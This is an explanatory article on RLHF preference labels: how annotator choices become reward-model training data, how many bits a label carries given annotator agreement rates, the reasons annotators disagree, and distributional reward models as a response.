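# How much information human preference labels carry in AI training

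## From a human judgment to a training label

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to use it helpfully, so later stages shape how it answers. When a task has a checkable result, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests, a program can score the answer. Much of what people ask for, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply, has no such check, so developers ask people to judge answers and train the model on the judgments. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

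In most of these judgments, an annotator, meaning a person who judges model outputs to produce training data, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The format is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, a point Lambert makes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. An annotator may read and think for several minutes, but training receives only a single choice. How much that choice reveals about what people want depends on what happens at each step between the annotator's judgment and the finished model.

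Developers now mix human labels with labels from other AI models, and Lambert describes the proportions as unknown for the latest models. Collection methods are also mostly secret, so one of the most detailed public accounts dates from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explained how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

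### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The annotator is a different person and sees only the text, not the user's reason for asking. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where it was very unclear. They acknowledged that the contractors' guesses could differ from what the user meant.

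The model then generates two responses. Response A is a friendly paragraph with storage tips that says "up to a week". Response B is a single line that says three or four days. The annotator compares only these two out of an enormous number of possible answers, so the winner may be incorrect and still be the better of the two.

The annotator half-remembers that a week is too long to keep rice. She likes the tips in A but chooses B by a small margin. The label, "B over A", leaves out her reason, what she liked about A, how strongly she preferred B and how unsure she was. Another annotator who thought A was dangerously wrong would have produced the same label, and so would one who chose B because it was shorter.

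Annotation interfaces often collect more than a choice between two responses. In early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and gave annotators room for notes. According to Lambert, the developers still reduced the scale to a binary choice for training. OpenAI's contractors rated the quality of responses from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made things up or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used these answers to compare finished models, but did not include them in the formula they used to learn from comparisons.

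Each training example is a triple: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It does not include the annotator's identity. OpenAI did keep track of who labelled what, since it later split its contractors into five groups to test whether labels from four of them would predict the choices of the fifth. If a second annotator preferred A, the dataset would hold two contradictory triples, and the fitted score would be a compromise between them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that once training has turned the labels into one number per response, nobody can tell from the number whether people disagreed.

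### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

That number comes from a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give each response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single value r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

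P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The log-odds of choosing response A over response B (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities of being chosen) equal A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, annotators should split evenly. If the rewards differ by 1, annotators should choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if the rewards differ by 2, 88% of the time.

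To fit the reward model, a developer minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B in the rice example. It then gives the annotator's choice, B, a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes B's score up and A's down. If the model had scored B one point above A, the loss would have been 0.31 and the push a little over a third as large. The annotator's hesitation changes neither the loss nor the push, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one. A large reward difference can emerge only if many similar comparisons come out the same way.

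The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A reward of zero therefore has no inherent meaning, and OpenAI set it by convention at the average score of answers its contractors had written. The score also compresses many factors into one number. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them, along with the annotator's psychology and the design of the interface.

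The model that the developer is actually trying to improve is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for producing responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In full, the developer maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref is the same model before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, with λ setting its strength. Developers need it because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, so the judgment about rice survived only as a small adjustment to a scoring function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this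 sequence as the canonical RLHF pipeline.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies each starting probability π_ref(y|x) by e^(r(x, y)/λ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The developer can then substitute the remaining expression into the loss and train the policy directly on the triples, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. This simplifies training but adds no data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*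 (Xing, 2026) notes that DPO relies on the same comparison signal as training with a separate reward model.

### Coins, medical tests and noisy lines

Information theory measures such losses in bits. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty of an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero.

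Mutual information measures how many bits observing one quantity removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The doctor's uncertainty about the disease is 1.75 bits. A test with three possible results reduces this by 0.345 bits on average, to 1.405. The three results occur about 40%, 44% and 17% of the time, so the test result has an entropy of 1.48 bits, and most of that information is not about the disease. A preference label's entropy can likewise be much higher than the information it carries about what it is meant to measure.

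A noisy channel is a process whose output depends imperfectly on its input. If a friend tosses a fair coin and reports each result over a line that flips one report in a hundred at random, the listener receives 0.92 bits per toss rather than 0.99, because the listener doesn't know which reports are wrong. If the line flips half of the reports, the listener receives no information, because the reports are right only as often as guesses would be. An annotator can be modelled as a noisy channel whose input is a considered judgment and whose output is a click. A click has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit, and errors reduce that amount.

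### What later steps cannot restore

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the idea of loss along the pipeline exact. Let J be the judgment, L the label and M the trained model, and suppose that M depends on J only through L. Then

I(J; M) ≤ I(J; L)

No later step can recover information about the judgment if the label left it out. If an annotator preferred B because they were worried about food poisoning, a larger reward model or a better loss function cannot extract that reason from the label "B over A".

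*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) starts the chain one step earlier, with a person's values, which lead to an internal judgment and then to the recorded signal. The signal can carry no more information about the values than the narrower of these two stages lets through. This bound alone does not establish how low the limit is for a real annotator.

The inequality applies to the whole collection of labels, though, and a collection can contain information that a single label lacks. If a hundred annotators compare the two rice answers and 88 choose B, the split shows something about how clear the difference seemed to them, but not their reasons for choosing.

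It also matters that the labels are the only route from judgment to model, and in practice they are not. The pretraining text surely included advice on food safety, and plenty of complaints about bad advice. Writing K for this prior knowledge, the bound becomes

I(J; M) ≤ I(J; K) + I(J; L given K)

The first term is what one could guess about the judgment from K before seeing any label, and the second is what the label adds for a learner that already has K. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe preference training as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's very wide knowledge and abilities. A model trained on a few labels like the one about rice might become careful about food safety in general, as though it had been given the reason. The labels would have helped to pick out a reason that came from pretraining.

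Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) proves in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* that a learner limited to human signals cannot reduce its error below a certain level, however much data it gets. The proof assumes that the learner gets all its information about the target from those signals; running code or looking things up can lower or remove the limit. It also assumes that the best fit to the human signal differs from the best fit to the target. Whether a particular pipeline has such a limit is therefore an empirical question.

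### A label as a mediated signal

A label is therefore indirect evidence of what someone wants, because it also depends on what they noticed, how they understood the task and which buttons they had. If the annotator had never heard that rice spoils, she would probably have chosen A instead for its friendly tips, even though she cared just as much about food safety. For this reason, Xing treats comparisons as measurements limited by attention rather than as directly revealed preferences.

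Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the standard pipeline depends on unstated assumptions, namely that the annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators' labels recovers the truth when they differ. They consider these assumptions reasonable when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden or ambiguous prompts, where people may form an opinion on the spot. Even a label that captures a preference faithfully reflects the particular people who were asked. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

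Other kinds of feedback capture human judgment differently. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys what a robot could learn from besides comparisons, including demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and a person's decision to switch it off. For language models, Lambert lists thumbs up or down, marks on individual words and written critiques. Graded ratings and edits are also feedback, as are response times and gaze, which Xing examines in a perceptual task. Harada and Oseki (2025) inferred preferences from the electrical brain activity of annotators who were only reading.

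Calling these signals informative can refer to how many bits a label carries, what those bits are about, or how well training uses them, and it helps to consider these separately. If an annotator decides by tossing a coin, each label has a full bit of entropy, but it carries information only about the coin toss. Labels from an annotator who always picks the longer response are informative about length. Bits also don't measure importance. Benish observes that learning that a patient with even odds of survival has died provides as much information as learning that a coin came up heads.

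How well training uses the information in human labels depends on the developer. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, which gives 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. The pairs overlap heavily. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted the training comparisons too closely to predict new ones well. They then processed all the pairs from each prompt together, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly with the same human labels.

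## How many bits one label can carry

The most information a label can carry depends on how many answers the annotator can give. With N possible answers, the ceiling is log₂ N bits, and a label reaches it only if all N answers are equally likely and the annotator makes no mistakes. A choice between two responses has a ceiling of one bit, and a five-point rating has a ceiling of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. An annotator who ranks K responses can put them in K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so the ceiling for a ranking is log₂ K! bits.

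| What the annotator provides | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 2 | 1 |
| Best of four responses | 4 | 2 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Eight-point preference scale | 8 | 3 |
| Ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.58 |
| Ranking of nine responses | 362,880 | 18.47 |

Developers have tried most of these formats. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four responses. Training often uses less information than annotators provide. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic reduced an eight-point scale to a binary choice, which discards up to two of the scale's three bits.

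People also cannot make full use of a fine scale. Pombo and Pelli (*Beauty isn't special*, 2023) asked 50 people to rate the beauty of photographs from 1 to 10, showing them each photograph five times. They calculated how much a single rating revealed about the same person's average rating of that photograph. The information grew as they added photographs but levelled off at 2.3 bits, about what five perfectly distinguished levels would give. The maximum for a 10-point scale is 3.32 bits. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller reported a similar figure of 2.6 bits for judgments of a single quality such as pitch. Pombo and Pelli chose photographs that ranged from plain to very beautiful, so ratings of two similar chatbot answers would probably carry less information.

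*Autocorrelation in category judgement* also puts the limit at about five levels, but argues against calling it a channel capacity, because capacity is a rate per unit of time. The table's figures are not rates either. A ranking of nine responses can carry 18 times as many bits as a single choice, but it takes the annotator much longer.

### Overlapping pairs

A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. The ranking can carry at most 4.58 bits, rather than the six bits that six separate choices could carry, because the results of some comparisons determine the others.

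For example, an annotator with no preference among three equally good responses, A, B and C, is equally likely to rank them in any of the six possible orders. A beats B in three of those orders, and A also beats C in two of those three, so learning that A beat B raises the chance that A beat C from 1/2 to 2/3. Three separate choices would have eight possible outcomes, but two of them are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) and cannot come from a ranking.

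The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(A over B over C) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C))) × e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C)))

With equal rewards this gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, the correct probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs gives 1/8. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) compares the two ways of fitting a reward. The estimates from both methods approach the true rewards as complete rankings accumulate, but with many rankings the pairwise estimates are less precise.

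Incomplete rankings can cause a worse problem. If each person reports only which item holds a certain position, such as third, a developer can still infer some pairwise comparisons. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that weighting all these comparisons equally can cause an error that remains even with unlimited data.

One way to get independent comparisons is to use only pairs that have no response in common, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does for its statistical tests. That leaves two of the six pairs from a ranking of four, and four of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine. OpenAI kept all the pairs when it trained InstructGPT but averaged the loss over each ranking. Without averaging, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts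 with more responses would dominate training. A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. With averaging, the two count equally, although the longer one can carry four times as many bits.

### From agreement rates to bits

Annotators' mistakes reduce the information in a label. Nobody can observe these mistakes directly, but the agreement rate gives a rough idea of how common they are. It is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response.

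Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that either response is equally likely to be it, and that each annotator errs with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

Each label then carries 1 − H(e) bits about the right answer, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

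Claude Shannon explained this subtraction in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory. He imagined an observer who sees the original and received messages and tells the receiver where the errors are. H(e) is the number of bits per symbol the observer would have to send. If 16% of labels are wrong, identifying them would take 0.64 bits per label, which leaves 0.36 bits.

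| Agreement rate | Error rate e | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 63% | 0.245 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 85% | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the contractors who trained InstructGPT, which corresponds to 0.36 bits per label. If agreement falls to 63%, the information falls by almost half, to about 0.2 bits per label. At 0.2 bits each, 100,000 labels hold about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets that range from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Even at 0.36 bits per label, these datasets would hold only 1.4 to 9 kilobytes each.

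The same reasoning works for other formats. In the 2019 project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on the best of four responses, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. If a mistaken annotator is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong responses, this implies that annotators are wrong 24% of the time and that each label carries 0.83 bits, out of a possible two.

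These figures also apply only when the learner has no idea which response is better. If a reward model already gives response B a 90% chance of being better, a label with an error rate of 0.16 adds only 0.14 bits.

### Where the conversion fails

The assumption of independent errors passes a rough check. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with the company's researchers 72% of the time. If annotators and researchers all erred independently at the same rate, the majority vote of three annotators would agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%.

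This check cannot detect mistakes that annotators and researchers share. If everyone overlooks the same false claim, they agree perfectly, and the formula gives a full bit per label. Agreement also rises when people confer. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which the formula converts to 0.83 bits. The discussion may have corrected mistakes or only made the answers more alike.

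Assuming a single error rate is also unrealistic. In the same project, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. As an extreme case, suppose that half of the comparisons are so easy that nobody errs, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Annotators will agree 75% of the time overall, which the formula converts to 0.40 bits per label. A learner that can tell which comparisons are easy gets 0.50 bits per label. One that can't gets only 0.19, because a quarter of the labels are wrong and it doesn't know which labels are less reliable. The conversion is therefore an estimate that can be too high or too low, not a strict limit.

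Mistakes may also lean one way. Averaging tends to cancel out errors only when they are equally likely in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was systematically biased in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

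The most doubtful assumption is that each comparison has one right answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, and proposes instead that labels shift with the annotator's state. Annotators may also want different things. If half prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, two annotators will agree only half the time, and the formula will give zero bits even if every label perfectly records what its annotator wants.

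### Random-looking labels

The error rate e doesn't distinguish between an annotator who struggles to choose because two responses are about equally good and one who misses an important difference. Xing separates these cases with a model in which limited attention weakens the effect of a real difference on the choice:

log-odds of choosing B over A = η + βΔ

Here Δ is B's reward minus A's, as the annotator would judge it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β scales the effect of that difference, and is zero if the annotator misses it entirely. The default η covers anything else that makes the annotator favour one response, such as its position on the screen or its format. When β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

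The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In that theory, β is one divided by the cost of information, so β is small when a difference is hard to check. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of annotators and derives it exactly only for a special case.

In the rice example, suppose B, the safer answer, is really better by Δ = 2. Annotators who take the difference fully into account (β = 1) choose B 88% of the time. If few of them think about food safety and β is 0.1, they choose B only 55% of the time. If A's friendly tone also pulls them towards A, with η = −0.5, they choose B 43% of the time, so the majority picks the worse answer.

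If β and η are both zero, each label is a coin toss and carries no information about the reward difference. For small β, Xing shows that the mutual information between the reward difference and the label is approximately

I(Δ; label) ≈ ½ σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) β² Var(Δ)

Var(Δ) is the variance of the reward differences that the learner considers possible. The result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The formula squares attention, β, because a small β shifts the choice probabilities in proportion to β, and the information grows with the square of that shift. If Δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, β is 0.2 and η is zero, the label has one bit of entropy but carries only 0.007 bits about which response is better.

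Xing also measured this information in an existing dataset where the right answers were known. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants looked at two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the direction and size of the gap between the bars. Almost all of this was about direction, since a choice carried only 0.0001 bits about size alone. The participants' multipliers ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, though these reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot answers, so the 0.33 bits may not carry over to preference labels.

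### Two kinds of even split

A developer may want to know how large a reward difference is, as well as which response is better. Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown number. If q is the probability that the annotator chooses B, and η and β are known, the Fisher information in one label about Δ is

β² q(1 − q)

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when q = 1/2, so for a given β an evenly matched pair is the most informative. This fits the usual view that close comparisons are the most informative about rewards. But the whole expression is at most β²/4, so even close comparisons provide very little information if annotators barely notice the relevant difference.

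With n labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1 / √(n β² q(1 − q)). Suppose 400 annotators compare two responses and split 200 to 200. If β = 1, the standard error is 0.1, and the developer can be fairly confident that the reward difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which would make the two responses about equally good. If β = 0.1, the standard error is 1, and the plausible range runs from −2 to 2. One response could then be much better than the other, as the safer answer is in the rice example.

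Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Both kinds produce identical labels, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the two responses equal scores in either case. A serious problem that annotators rarely notice, such as a subtle bug in code, would then hardly affect the reward.

The developer's confidence in the first case depends on knowing β. If β and Δ are both unknown, the developer can estimate only their product from the labels (after subtracting any known default), so a large difference with little attention fits the labels as well as a small difference with full attention. In Xing's analysis, the Fisher information matrix has rank one, meaning each label constrains only one combination of the unknowns.

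### The minimum number of labels

To work out how many labels it takes just to establish which of two responses is better, Xing considers the simplest case, in which η is zero, β is known, and the reward difference is either +δ or −δ. Annotators choose B with probability σ(βδ) if B is better, and with probability 1 − σ(βδ) if A is better.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how strongly one label favours the true possibility over the false one, on average. Here it equals

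D = βδ tanh(βδ/2) ≤ (βδ)²/2

The evidence from independent labels adds up, so n labels provide nD. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict, whichever response is better. Keeping errors below α requires the two possible distributions of n labels to differ by at least 1 − 2α in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most √(nD/2). Combining the two conditions gives

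n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / D ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error and βδ = 0.2, as in the rice example with δ = 2 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 4 × 0.81 / 0.04 = 81 labels. Halving attention quadruples the minimum to 324. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

The actual requirement is higher than this bound. The best rule here is to go with the majority, which needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time because each label is right only 55% of the time. If annotators took the difference fully into account, three labels would be enough.

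Xing extends the argument to a learner that must identify the right reward function among many candidates. If the log-odds always lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the learner needs at least about 280 labels to pick the right one of 1,024 candidates with 90% reliability, even if it chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling that number adds only about 30 labels.

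A developer doesn't need hundreds of labels on the same pair, because a reward model learns from similar comparisons together. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a simple reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. In that model, a label gives information only about the weights of features on which the two responses differ, so a pair of equally safe answers doesn't help estimate the weight on safety. Hundreds of different pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, could together establish that weight.

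Pooling works only if the default tendencies cancel out across the pairs. If unsafe answers are usually friendlier and annotators choose the safe answer only 43% of the time, more labels will make the reward model more likely to score the unsafe answers higher.

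## How often annotators agree, and why they differ

Developers usually judge the quality of preference labels by how often annotators agree, and agreement rates vary between projects. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time. On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with the company's researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the researchers' choices were clearly not a perfect standard.

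Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the InstructGPT contractors. They also hired a second group without the test, to see whether the model would suit people who had supplied none of its training data. Members of the unscreened group agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, so screening is not necessary for agreement at this level.

Agreement was lower in Anthropic's early work on Claude. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on average, which it calls poor. Anthropic had assessed the crowdworkers mainly on the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF.

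### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how often annotators would agree by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators picked the best of four responses, and two annotators made the same choice 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement with four responses and 50% with two.

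A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept the same mix of answers but gave them in random order. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0. For a choice between two responses in random positions, κ is 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate. Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26, and OpenAI's 46% on four responses becomes 0.28, so by this measure the two are about equally far above chance.

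When nearly all the answers are the same, agreement can be very high while κ is zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should act on a user's remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether the request in each of 400 test situations was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, but they never rejected the same one. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, while chance would give 97.77%, so κ was −0.01. Their agreement provides no evidence that either could recognise a bad request. The same annotators agreed less often, 87.7% of the time, on which candidate replies were acceptable. Their answers to that question were more mixed, and κ was 0.73.

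For ratings on a scale, many datasets report a weighted version of κ that depends on how far apart two ratings are:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators rate how much better one response is than another, from −3 to 3. On half of the pairs, the better response is obvious, and both annotators give 3 or −3, depending on which response is better. On the other half, they cannot tell, and each gives 1 or −1 at random. Overall, they favour the same response 75% of the time, so the ordinary κ for their choices is 0.5. The average squared gap between their ratings is 1, compared with 10 expected by chance, so the weighted κ is 0.9. The weighted κ can therefore be high even when annotators often disagree about which response is better.

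Filtering also affects agreement figures. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, about 1,000 annotators rated responses on a five-point scale. The weighted κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. As with the comparisons that OpenAI's researchers discussed, higher agreement need not mean fewer mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated a weighted κ of only 0.389 for the same project, using the difference between two responses' scores and including examples that the public release had left out because annotators disagreed too much. Nvidia's later and larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has a weighted κ above 0.8 in every subset.

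*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a different kind of agreement, between people's choices and their own choices three days later.

| Source | Comparison between | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Two annotators | Best of four responses, two tasks | 38% and 46% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two annotators | Better of two summaries | 72% |
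| Ouyang and colleagues | Two contractors; two unscreened annotators | Responses to instructions | 73%; 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | Better of two chatbot replies | 63% |
| *HelpSteer2* | Annotators | Helpfulness of one response | Weighted κ 0.465, then 0.706 after review |
| Zhang and colleagues | Annotators of HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Weighted κ 0.389 |
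| Zhang and colleagues | Annotators of MultiPref | Which response is better, and how much | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Annotators | Which response is better, and how much | Weighted κ above 0.8 |
| *PairPref* | Two annotators | Whether a reply is acceptable | 87.7%, κ 0.73 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | Better answer to one's own question | 68% |

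### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several judgments per pair. The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in its helpfulness scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

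In 39% of response pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

Random mistakes could produce rates like these. If four annotators each erred independently 16% of the time, they would be unanimous on only half of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read the responses in 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to check the list. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

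| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
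| Safety | Whether safety concerns justified a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model was right to say it could not do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or considered less serious | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. An annotator could prefer either response without making a mistake. In one underspecified task, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the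 other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. Responses often differ in length even when all annotators agree, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement. Classifying the causes also required judgment, and the three researchers' agreement on the exact set of causes for each pair was κ = 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

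### Decisive scores for divisive pairs

A reward model should ideally give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators. To see whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset. One model, trained to predict annotators' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, treated divisive pairs more like clear wins than ties. Its scores for the two responses differed on average by 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority's choice, 1.34 when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie.

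Bradley–Terry models had the same problem, even when they were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice. A policy trained on scores from such models would learn to satisfy only one group of annotators.

AI judges, language models that developers use to compare responses, were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. Picking a winner when annotators diverge can penalise a model for a reasonable policy. The researchers examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge, and found 21 on which some models complied and others refused. The judge always favoured complying. In six other cases a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five of them.

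Their solution is a distributional reward model, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. For response A, it predicts a mean reward μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, which represents how much annotators' opinions of A vary. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

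The correlation ρ is included because people tend to judge similar responses alike. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. With these ranges, the model can predict what share of annotators will give each answer, and training brings the predictions closer to the actual shares.

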